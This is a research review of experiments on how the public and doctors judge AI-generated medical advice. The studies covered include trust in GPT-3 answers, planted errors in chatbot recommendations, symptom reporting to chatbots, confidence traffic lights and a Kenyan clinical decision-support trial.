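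## Experiments with the public on health questions

A wrong verdict on a headline usually leaves the reader with a false belief, but wrong medical advice can also lead someone to take the wrong drug or stay away from hospital. Researchers have studied whether people without medical training can tell bad advice from good, and what they would do after reading it. People seem to notice glaring errors but miss many plausible ones. When they have to describe the symptoms themselves, they can also end up with a wrong answer from a model that could have given the right one.

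### Weak answers from GPT-3

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients' questions. Four doctors then judged whether each answer was accurate, replying "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers sorted 56% of the answers into a high-accuracy group and 44% into a low-accuracy group.

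In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions, every one with an answer from a doctor or GPT-3. They didn't know which had written it. The figures below are average ratings from 1 to 5, except in the first row.

| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Found it trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Found it complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
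| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Would seek medical attention afterwards | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

People trusted the weak AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers and were about as willing to follow them. They trusted the weak answers only 0.2 points less than the good AI answers, so GPT-3's accuracy seems to have made little difference to their trust.

Some of the low-accuracy answers may have been reasonable, so people who trusted them may not have been mistaken. An answer went into that group even if three doctors answered "maybe" and one answered "yes". The doctors also knew that an AI had written the answers. In a further test, Shekar and colleagues found that doctors rated AI answers as less accurate than other doctors' answers when they knew the source, but found no significant difference when the doctors didn't know it.

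The doctors' answers were also a fairly easy standard to match. They were short forum posts, some hurried and full of typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand than the AI answers.

Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, cite this experiment as evidence that patients often trust AI advice more than clinicians' advice, even when it is wrong. This overstates the result, because the participants were imagining themselves as patients and didn't know the source of the answers, and the small lead of the low-accuracy answers over the doctors' could be due to chance. When Shekar and colleagues added labels in another experiment, people trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when they were labelled as a doctor's than when they were labelled as AI's.

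### Wrong advice that people noticed

A later survey found a much larger response to errors. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to rate 15 short chatbot exchanges. These covered chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. An AI tool wrote the exchanges, and five of the answers were deliberately wrong. Participants trusted the wrong answers less than the others, by about 2 points on a seven-point scale. Age, gender, confidence in understanding health information and previous use of medical chatbots made no significant difference.

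Many people still missed the errors. On average across the five wrong answers, 58% of participants disagreed that the advice was accurate (their catch rate as fact-checkers), 23% agreed and the rest were neutral. For the ten right answers, 75% agreed and 14% disagreed (their false-flag rate).

Those two rates can also be used to estimate how often a reader's doubt is justified. A third of the answers in the survey were wrong, so by Bayes' rule about 68% of the answers that people rejected were wrong. If a chatbot were wrong only 5% of the time and readers kept the same two rates, the figure would be about 18%. As chatbots improve, a reader's doubt is therefore less likely to be justified, even if the reader is as perceptive as before.

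Participants spotted some errors much more easily than others. One answer described heartburn as "never dangerous", and only 11% thought it was accurate. A more plausible-sounding answer attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration and suggested rest and water, and 36% accepted it.

Participants hardly noticed the intended tone of the answers. When asked how confident the answers sounded, they gave the confidently worded ones an average of 4.9 out of 7 and the tentative ones 5.0. They rated wrong answers as sounding less confident than right ones (4.0 versus 5.4), so they may have judged the tone partly by whether they believed the content.

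Tone made almost no difference to people's willingness to follow correct advice. When the advice was wrong, they were more willing to follow the two tentative answers (3.7) than the three confident ones (2.6). Tone may not be the cause, since these answers concerned different health problems. But hedging makes a wrong answer harder to reject, because "probably just eye strain" allows for other explanations, unlike "never dangerous".

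### Why the two results differ

A fall of 2 points is a third of the range of a seven-point scale, while the 0.2-point difference in the GPT-3 experiment is only a twentieth of the range of a five-point scale. The kind of error most likely explains this gap. Denecke and Gabarron had an AI tool write answers that were meant to be wrong, whereas the doctors in the GPT-3 experiment gave lower ratings to answers from a model that had not been told to make mistakes, including answers that none of them called inaccurate.

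The questions also differed in difficulty. Most adults know something about heartburn and fever, but far fewer could judge an answer to one of the HealthTap questions. It asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, in which air collects under the skin. The doctor on HealthTap answered no, and GPT-3 answered that it might.

Denecke and Gabarron also made it easier to compare answers. Participants saw three answers about each health problem in a fixed order, and judging by the numbering, the wrong one always came second. A reader who had just seen good advice about chest pain could therefore compare the next answer with it, and could go back to change earlier ratings. People who consult a chatbot usually see one answer. Shekar and colleagues came closer to this by giving each participant a random selection of questions.

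The samples are a less convincing explanation, since both experiments recruited around 100 people online. The newer study's accuracy labels are a weakness, because its two authors assigned them without having a clinician check them. This probably matters little for an answer as bad as the one on heartburn, but more for borderline answers, such as one of the supposedly accurate answers about a child's fever, which 30% of participants rejected.

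Both experiments asked participants whether they would follow advice meant for somebody else, so they didn't measure what people do, and the answers had no consequences for participants. Kopka and colleagues came closer to measuring reliance. They gave 385 people in the UK a description of symptoms and asked whether they would seek emergency care, see a doctor within days or look after themselves. Participants then read advice from o3, an OpenAI model, and chose again. The researchers counted reliance only among people whose first choice had differed from the AI's advice, which excluded people who had already agreed with it.

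They used this test to validate a questionnaire about trust and distrust in a particular piece of advice. People's answers were more closely related to their reliance on the advice than their answers to existing questionnaires about trust in technology were. A person's general opinion of AI is therefore a fairly poor guide to whether they will rely on a specific answer about their chest pain.

### Advice that sounds right

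People without medical knowledge have to judge advice partly by whether it fits what they already believe. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, compared how much this fit and the source of the advice influence people. They showed 1,502 US adults conversations in which a patient got advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Some participants read advice most people would expect, such as going straight to hospital with chest discomfort. Others read accurate but surprising advice, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because other details made a heart attack unlikely.

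Participants rated the human nurse's advice 3.53 out of 5 for credibility, ChatGPT's 3.21 and the AI nurse's 3.13. The difference between the two AI sources could be due to chance, so describing a system as a medical specialist did not appear to make its advice more credible. Participants rated surprising advice 0.34 points lower than expected advice, about the same as the gap between AI and human advice. Surprising advice lowered the rating by 0.20 points for a question about diet and 0.48 for one about chest pain.

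The surprising advice to stay at home with chest pain was accurate, so rejecting it would have been under-reliance. Wariness is still understandable, because a missed heart attack can be fatal and a needless trip to hospital only takes up an evening. But judging advice by whether it fits common sense could make a fact-checker less useful, because its most valuable answers often contradict what the user believes. This habit also lets through errors that sound plausible, such as the advice about eye strain.

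People who thought they understood their health better than most doctors do, or who preferred home remedies, rated the AI nurse as slightly more competent. These attitudes accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings, and the relationship did not appear for ChatGPT. Still, people who are reluctant to see a doctor may be among the more willing to consult a medical chatbot, and they are less likely to have a doctor correct its mistakes.

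Landrum and colleagues varied the political slant of advice in a conversation about freezing eggs to preserve fertility. Participants perceived about as much bias when the advice came from an AI as when it came from a nurse. Any reputation AI has for being more neutral than news organisations may not extend to health, where people already tend to trust nurses.

### A button for checking the answer

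People who can't judge an answer themselves can still verify it. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and got a false answer, such as that ginger could be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. The assistant was highly conversational for some participants and much less so for the rest.

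Participants also got one of four versions of the verification feature:

- no way to verify the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button they had to click before continuing
- a button they could click or ignore

In the Penn State study mentioned earlier, a more conversational style raised trust. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements. Denecke and Gabarron found a weak effect of tone in their survey, but they varied how certain the chatbot sounded. A chatbot can sound conversational without sounding certain, so the two results are compatible.

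The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the answer, and nearly half clicked it when verification was optional. The people who chose to click may already have been more sceptical than the rest. Similar self-selection may have affected the results for ChatGPT's optional fact-checks of headlines.

Suppose, for example, that the optional button has no effect on anyone, and that half of the users rate the assistant's credibility at 3 out of 7 while the other half rate it at 5. A group without a button would average 4. If only the more doubtful half click, the people who clicked would average 3, and the button would seem to have lowered trust by one point.

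Everyone in the compulsory-button group had to click, so comparing that whole group with the group that had no button would avoid self-selection. Even then, the experiment couldn't show whether buttons improve people's judgement or just make them doubt everything, because the assistant never gave a correct answer.

Other research supports the concern about self-selection. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six general-knowledge questions and a chatbot that was right on half of them. A browser extension recorded which websites they visited. Whether people verified an answer depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as their trust in chatbots, rather than on the answer. Some people always checked and others never did. If people also check health answers mostly out of habit, a change in a chatbot's error rate may have little effect on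 how often they check.

People who consulted another AI tended to do better on these questions, but those who searched the web did not. This is a correlation, so consulting another AI may not have caused the better results, and two AI systems could share the same error. A warm conversational style made people more likely to agree with wrong answers. Similarly, a conversational style raised trust in the health assistant.

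All of these experiments were also short, and a single session can't show whether months of using a convenient AI system weaken a person's habit of thinking critically about its answers. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* describes this possibility as "learned dependency".

### Describing symptoms to a chatbot

People with symptoms have to decide what to tell the chatbot. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 people in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema with friends. Participants imagined being the patient, chose one of five courses of action ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

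The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any method they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

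The researchers also gave each full scenario directly to the models. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model named one when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| One came up in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

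The control group named a relevant condition in a little under half of all cases, and its odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the participants who used chatbots. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action. About 43% of all responses on this question were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

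The first large loss came when participants described the scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. Doctors are trained to ask about symptoms because patients often don't know which ones matter. Some participants also narrowed the conversation by asking leading questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress.

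The models made mistakes of their own. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number. Twice, a model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the participant gave more details.

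The second loss was larger. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but at most about half of those participants included one in their final answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list, compared with 39% of the conditions participants then named. Participants were therefore barely better at picking out the right conditions than if they had chosen at random from the models' suggestions.

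Much of this loss did not involve a hallucination. A model can accurately list three possible causes of a headache when only one is relevant, and the user can pick one of the other two. A user can also leave out a symptom that would have changed the model's answer, even if the answer was sensible for the question asked.

Near-perfect suggestions alone might have helped participants only a little. If the models had mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of conversations, as often as they did when given the full scenarios, and participants had still taken it up half the time, they would have named one in roughly 48% of cases, about the same as the control group. To do much better, participants would also have needed clearer answers, such as ones that ranked the possible conditions and explained which symptoms pointed to each.

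The models' accuracy mattered more for the course of action. Given the full scenario, the models chose correctly only 56% of the time on average, so even a participant who followed that advice perfectly would often have been wrong. A better model could have improved those results considerably if participants described their symptoms well enough.

Standard tests predicted these problems poorly. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where its users scored below 20%. They also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult.

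The experiment has two main weaknesses. The first is that the participants were not ill. Someone with a terrible headache might describe it more fully than someone reading about it, or might be too frightened to describe it clearly. The second is that the conversations took place between August and October 2024, so the models are now old. Newer models may ask better questions, but higher exam scores alone wouldn't be evidence of that.

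### Checking a claim and seeking a diagnosis

These experiments involve different tasks, and their results don't all apply equally to fact-checking.

| Experiment | What participants did | Closest everyday task |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and Sundar | Sent a prepared question and rated a false answer | Checking a claim |
| Shekar and colleagues | Rated answers to other people's medical questions | Judging advice |
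| Denecke and Gabarron | Rated replies to people with common symptoms | Judging advice |
| Landrum and colleagues | Rated advice on diet, chest pain and egg freezing | Judging advice |
| Kopka and colleagues | Chose where to seek care before and after reading advice | Deciding whether to seek care |
| Bean and colleagues | Described symptoms and named possible conditions | Seeking a diagnosis |

A question such as whether ginger cures cancer contains nearly all the information needed to answer it, and the answer is a single verdict. Both main losses in the experiment by Bean and colleagues should therefore be smaller for such questions, so their results are weak evidence that chatbots are bad at debunking health rumours. None of these experiments had people use a working chatbot to check a mixture of true and false health claims, as other experiments did with headlines.

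The distinction doesn't hold when users ask about their own case. The safety of a supplement may depend on the person's other medicines, kidney function or pregnancy, even though it sounds like a claim to check. The man who ate sodium bromide may have had this problem, if his question didn't make clear that he was asking about food.

### Newer models

Tests of newer models suggest that their answers are better but not yet safe to follow unsupervised. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared GPT-5.5 with two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the most clinically acceptable answers and was the most consistent when asked the same questions again. All three models underestimated the urgency of some cases, missed warning signs and made major safety errors, particularly in acute cases.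 The researchers tested the models alone, so the results don't account for what patients might omit or misunderstand.

Google has tried to improve how chatbots talk with patients. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes an experiment that Google offered to 5,960 US adults through its health app. It compared an ordinary chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of an agent that takes people through set steps to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians judged the agents' conversations more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's circumstances than the chatbot's, and about as safe. People who used the agents more often reported feeling prepared and confident about what to ask.

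A structured conversation could reduce the first loss in the experiment by Bean and colleagues, because the user no longer has to guess which details matter, but it is less clear that it would reduce the second. Users can feel prepared without having understood the advice, and many participants who named the wrong conditions had just had a conversation that mentioned the right one.

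## Studies with doctors

In experiments, medical expertise makes people less likely to be misled by a chatbot's errors, but even specialists accept a large share of wrong advice. These experiments don't show that clinicians rely too much on AI in everyday work. Clinicians in Kenya ignored or only partly followed most of the serious warnings from a model that checked their decisions, although nearly all of its advice was sound.

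### Wrong advice about X-rays

Doctors were accepting bad advice before chatbots existed. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues asked 265 doctors in the US and Canada to diagnose eight patients from chest X-rays and short case notes. About half were radiologists, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each case came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts wrote all eight, but the researchers told some doctors that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

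Labeling the advice as coming from an AI or from a colleague made no significant difference to the doctors' accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from an AI, but they relied on it about as much. From the ratings alone, they would have seemed less likely to be misled by an AI's errors than by a colleague's.

The table shows how the doctors responded to the two wrong suggestions. The last two rows are averages worked out from the paper's other figures.

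| | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected both wrong suggestions | 28% | 17% |
| Rejected one | 44% | 41% |
| Rejected neither | 28% | 42% |
| Average share of wrong advice rejected | 50% | 38% |
| Average share of right advice rejected | 10% | 25% |

Radiologists caught more errors than the other doctors, even though they rejected less advice overall (about 20%, against 28%). Their expertise made them better at recognizing which suggestions were wrong. The odds that a suggestion was wrong rose about fivefold when a radiologist rejected it, but only by about half when one of the other doctors did.

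Radiologists missed half of the errors in their own field. Members of the public did slightly better in Denecke and Gabarron's survey, but doubting bad advice about heartburn is much easier than spotting a faint abnormality behind the heart. Gaube and colleagues included X-rays with problems in places that doctors often overlook, and wrong advice greatly reduced doctors' accuracy on those. The scoring was also generous, because a doctor who rejected a wrong diagnosis got full credit even if the alternative they offered was wrong too.

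Experience also makes a difference among radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists rated 80%, 81% and 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestions were correct, and 20%, 25% and 46% when they were wrong. If a hospital's tool were nearly always right, its junior and senior radiologists would therefore perform about equally well until the tool made a mistake.

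### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

Neither of those experiments used a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one that did, which Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences, and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which included how to evaluate its answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. Half of the doctors got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

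Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%, an unadjusted difference of 11.6 points. The widely quoted effect of 14.0 points is the adjusted difference, with a margin of error from 8.3 to 19.7. The doctors' first-choice diagnoses were also less accurate when the advice contained errors, averaging 76.1% against 90.5%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

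Some descriptions of the trial get the comparison wrong. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026), a notice for a talk, describes the 14 points as a drop relative to "unassisted physicians". But every doctor in the trial could consult GPT-4o, so the result shows how much worse flawed advice is than good advice, not whether it is worse than no advice.

The average also understates the harm each error did. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had good advice, the whole difference came from the other three, where the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points per case. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors had no effect on the rest, they lowered the scores of those who consulted it by about 40 points per case.

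An earlier trial by the same group, reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did compare doctors who had a language model with doctors who had only conventional resources. Among the 58 AI-trained doctors in Pakistan who completed it, those with a model averaged 71.4% and those without one averaged 42.6%. The lower score is far below the 73.3% that doctors later scored with half their advice wrong, but this is weak evidence that badly flawed advice is better than none. The doctors were different, the cases may have been too, and three good recommendations could have made up for three bad ones. On a single case, bad advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly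 below its starting level.

The earlier trial also found under-reliance. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors using it, so they must have rejected, overlooked or never asked for much useful advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes another randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. Doctors can evidently score lower both by ignoring a model when it is right and by following it when it is wrong, and simply telling them to trust AI less would lead them to ignore more correct advice.

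The trial shows that 20 hours of AI training didn't fully protect doctors, but it had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the training helped. A shorter lesson may not be enough for beginners either. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do before using a chatbot to work through a diagnosis, and they did not reliably distinguish the chatbot's helpful influence from its harmful influence.

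### A traffic light for each recommendation

Doctors can't examine every recommendation with equal care, so showing them which ones to doubt could be more useful than a general warning. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation.

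According to the registered plan, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists under the same title, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determines the light's color. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only if all three models are 100% confident. One of the three models also wrote the recommendations, so only two of the ratings come from other models.

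Doctors who saw the ratings scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the entire gain came from the three cases with planted errors, it was about 15 points per case. That would be roughly half of what each error took off scores in the first trial, though the doctors and the model were different. The traffic-light ratings may not explain the whole gain, because the same doctors also saw ChatGPT's test accuracy. That figure was presumably well above 50%, so by itself it would have led doctors to overrate advice that was wrong half the time.

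Averaging works well when one model is overconfident and the others aren't. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%, and two of the models miss an error in a recommendation. If both are 100% confident, the third has to rate the recommendation below 70% to bring the average under 90% and turn the light red. At 75%, the average is about 92% and the light is orange. If all three models miss the error and are fully confident, the light is green, and the doctor has more reason to accept a wrong recommendation than without a light.

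How often all three models miss the same error depends on how much their mistakes overlap. If each model misses one error in five and their misses are unrelated, all three miss the same error less than 1% of the time. If they always miss the same errors, the rate is 20%, and adding more models of the same kind wouldn't help. The real rate is probably somewhere in between, because different companies' models learn from much of the same text.

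The trial was probably an easy test in this respect. The researchers inserted the errors into the recommendations, and GPT-5.1 might not have made those mistakes itself. A model may readily notice someone else's error but rate its own highly, because whatever led it to the wrong diagnosis could also lead it to rate that diagnosis as correct. A stronger test would use the model's own mistakes and report the light's colour for each one.

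### When half the advice is wrong

Qazi and colleagues made half of the advice wrong because each doctor saw only six cases, and with a model that was wrong 5% of the time, most doctors would never have seen an error. But no hospital would keep using a system that was wrong half the time, so the study's main figures don't show how much worse doctors would do in ordinary use.

If each error lowers the score by 28 points, the average loss depends on how common errors are. It is 14 points when half of the advice is wrong, as in the first trial, but would be 1.4 points at a 5% error rate and about 0.3 at 1%. The last two figures are much smaller than the 11.5 points by which doctors fell short of the model in the earlier trial. At realistic error rates, doctors might therefore lose more points by neglecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, at least on this kind of score. An average score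 does not show how badly a single error, such as a missed heart attack, can harm a patient.

The 28-point loss may not stay the same at lower error rates either. Doctors may examine recommendations more closely after noticing a planted error, but barely read them after seeing hundreds of good ones, much as people miss more hazards or tumours when these are rare. But even if each error did twice as much harm when errors were rare, the average loss at a 5% error rate would be under 3 points.

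Rarer errors would also make the traffic light less useful. Suppose it turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of the recommendations are wrong, 89% of red lights are justified, but if 5% are wrong, only 30% are. Doctors who keep finding nothing wrong may then start to ignore the light. The 7.6-point gain would shrink to about 0.8 points, not counting any harm from false alarms.

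### A model that checks clinicians' decisions

The Kenyan evidence comes from real patients and a system in which clinicians make a decision before a model checks it. This is closer to fact-checking than asking a chatbot for a diagnosis. It may also reduce a risk that Gaube and colleagues describe, in which seeing advice at the start leads doctors to look for evidence that fits it.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built a system called AI Consult into its electronic patient records. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers rather than doctors, and have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe how the system works in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, GPT-4o reviews everything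 entered so far. A green tick means it has found no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician can ignore, and a red pop-up marks a serious one that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician always makes the final decision.

Penda randomly gave half its clinicians access to AI Consult in early 2025, and the study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors, 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, and 10% fewer errors in ordering tests.

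These are relative reductions. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14. That implies diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The panel was evidently strict, and its members often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. They judged only what was in the record, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the reviewers.

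At first, the warnings changed little. A visit counted as "left in red" if the final check on any part of it was still red. In the first weeks this happened in 35 to 40% of visits, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Penda then made the system faster, had respected colleagues coach the staff, and showed clinicians how their own rates compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4%, which could have been chance, to 13%.

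The same underlying model had a much larger effect once managers encouraged clinicians to act on its alerts. This suggests that reliance doesn't depend on accuracy alone. Such encouragement also carries a risk, because a clinician whose manager tracks unresolved alerts has a reason to comply with a wrong one. By the end of the study, at least a tenth of the clinicians with the tool were leaving no visits with an unresolved red alert.

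Clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer alerts over time. The share of their visits in which at least one part was rated red on its first check fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among the other clinicians. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned from the alerts, though the clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid them.

### False alarms and missed errors

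The table shows how often the panel's reviewers found an error for each colour of the last check. These rates give some idea of how far clinicians could trust each colour.

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Errors in diagnosis and treatment were about twice as common under red as under green. The colour did not predict whether the clinician had ordered the right tests. Reviewers found no meaningful error in more than half of the diagnoses left in red, but this probably exaggerates how often the tool raised a false alarm. When a clinician corrected a real error, the alert usually disappeared, so the remaining alerts included many that clinicians had considered and rejected.

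A fifth of the diagnoses and a third of the treatments with a green tick contained errors, which deserve more attention than they usually get. If the tool misses an error, the patient is no worse off than without the tool, unless the clinician sees the tick and stops thinking about the case. The study did not test whether clinicians did this.

Penda worked hard to limit false alarms, because its clinicians started to ignore alerts when there were too many. An early version raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that were reasonable to point out but that a busy clinic couldn't practically fill, so Penda relaxed the threshold. In another early version, acknowledging one alert could set off the next. Some problems remained. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything.

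Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study. Penda reviewed them and found none in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm. In three cases where clinicians had the tool, following its alerts might have prevented or reduced harm. In one of these, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. The tool had recommended giving oxygen, but the alerts did not display reliably at that stage, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

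### What happened to patients

The first study found no significant difference in how many patients felt better eight days later, although stories of cases where the tool helped are easy to find. One clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have sent a boy home if AI Consult hadn't checked her work. She instead referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. Such stories can't show how often the tool changes a patient's health.

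*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a larger follow-up test of patients' outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without AI Consult, and analysed 9,347 patients who visited between April and July 2025. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured AI Consult, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, so the trial found no significant benefit but doesn't rule out a small one.

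This result is compatible with the earlier finding of fewer errors. Experts reviewed 2,000 of the trial's records and, as before, judged the diagnoses and treatment plans better when clinicians had AI Consult. Most patients at these clinics recover whether or not the clinician makes a mistake, so even a real reduction in errors might prevent few treatment failures within two weeks.

The trial also measured bad advice more realistically than the experiments with planted errors. Experts reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts and rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, about 4% neutral and another 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of these cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinicians' response was justified in 28% of cases.

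In these clinics, under-reliance was more common than over-reliance. Unlike Penda's managers in the first study, Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, which may be one reason clinicians acted on so little of its advice. Encouraging them to follow more of it would probably help on balance, since the tool gave about 22 acceptable pieces of advice for every bad one. But a clinician who got used to following every red alert would also follow the bad ones, including the 11 in 1,000 that the experts rated plainly unsafe and inappropriate.

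## Experiments on warnings, explanations, sources and checking tools

A newsroom or clinic usually can't change how often its language model is wrong, but it can change how it presents each answer. It can add a warning, an explanation or links to sources, or ask people for their own judgement first. The best change would make people reject more wrong answers while still accepting the right ones, but many changes raise or lower acceptance of both.

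Whether that is worthwhile depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose a remedy makes people reject an extra share *w* of the wrong answers, but also an extra share *r* of the right ones. If the model is right a share *a* of the time, people make more correct decisions only when

(1 − *a*)*w* > *ar*.

If the model is right half the time, as in most of these experiments, *w* only has to be larger than *r*. If it is right 95% of the time, *w* has to be more than 19 times as large. Someone checking a drug dose might still accept a lower ratio of *w* to *r*, because following a wrong answer could do them far more harm than doubting a right one.

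### General warnings

Many chatbots display a short notice that they can make mistakes. Researchers in Germany tested a similar disclaimer in a study published in 2026. They showed 508 adults a chat in which a fictional chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some participants first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might be of poor quality. The disclaimer did not significantly change how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers.

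Many participants may not have taken in the disclaimer, since 55% failed a recall question on what they had read about the data sources. But excluding them hardly changed the results. Participants' existing attitudes to chatbots were far more closely related to their ratings than the disclaimer was. The named source of the information also mattered more than the disclaimer. In a second experiment, with 1,059 people, trust averaged 5.11 out of 7 when the information came from the chatbot and 5.64 when it came from a human scientist.

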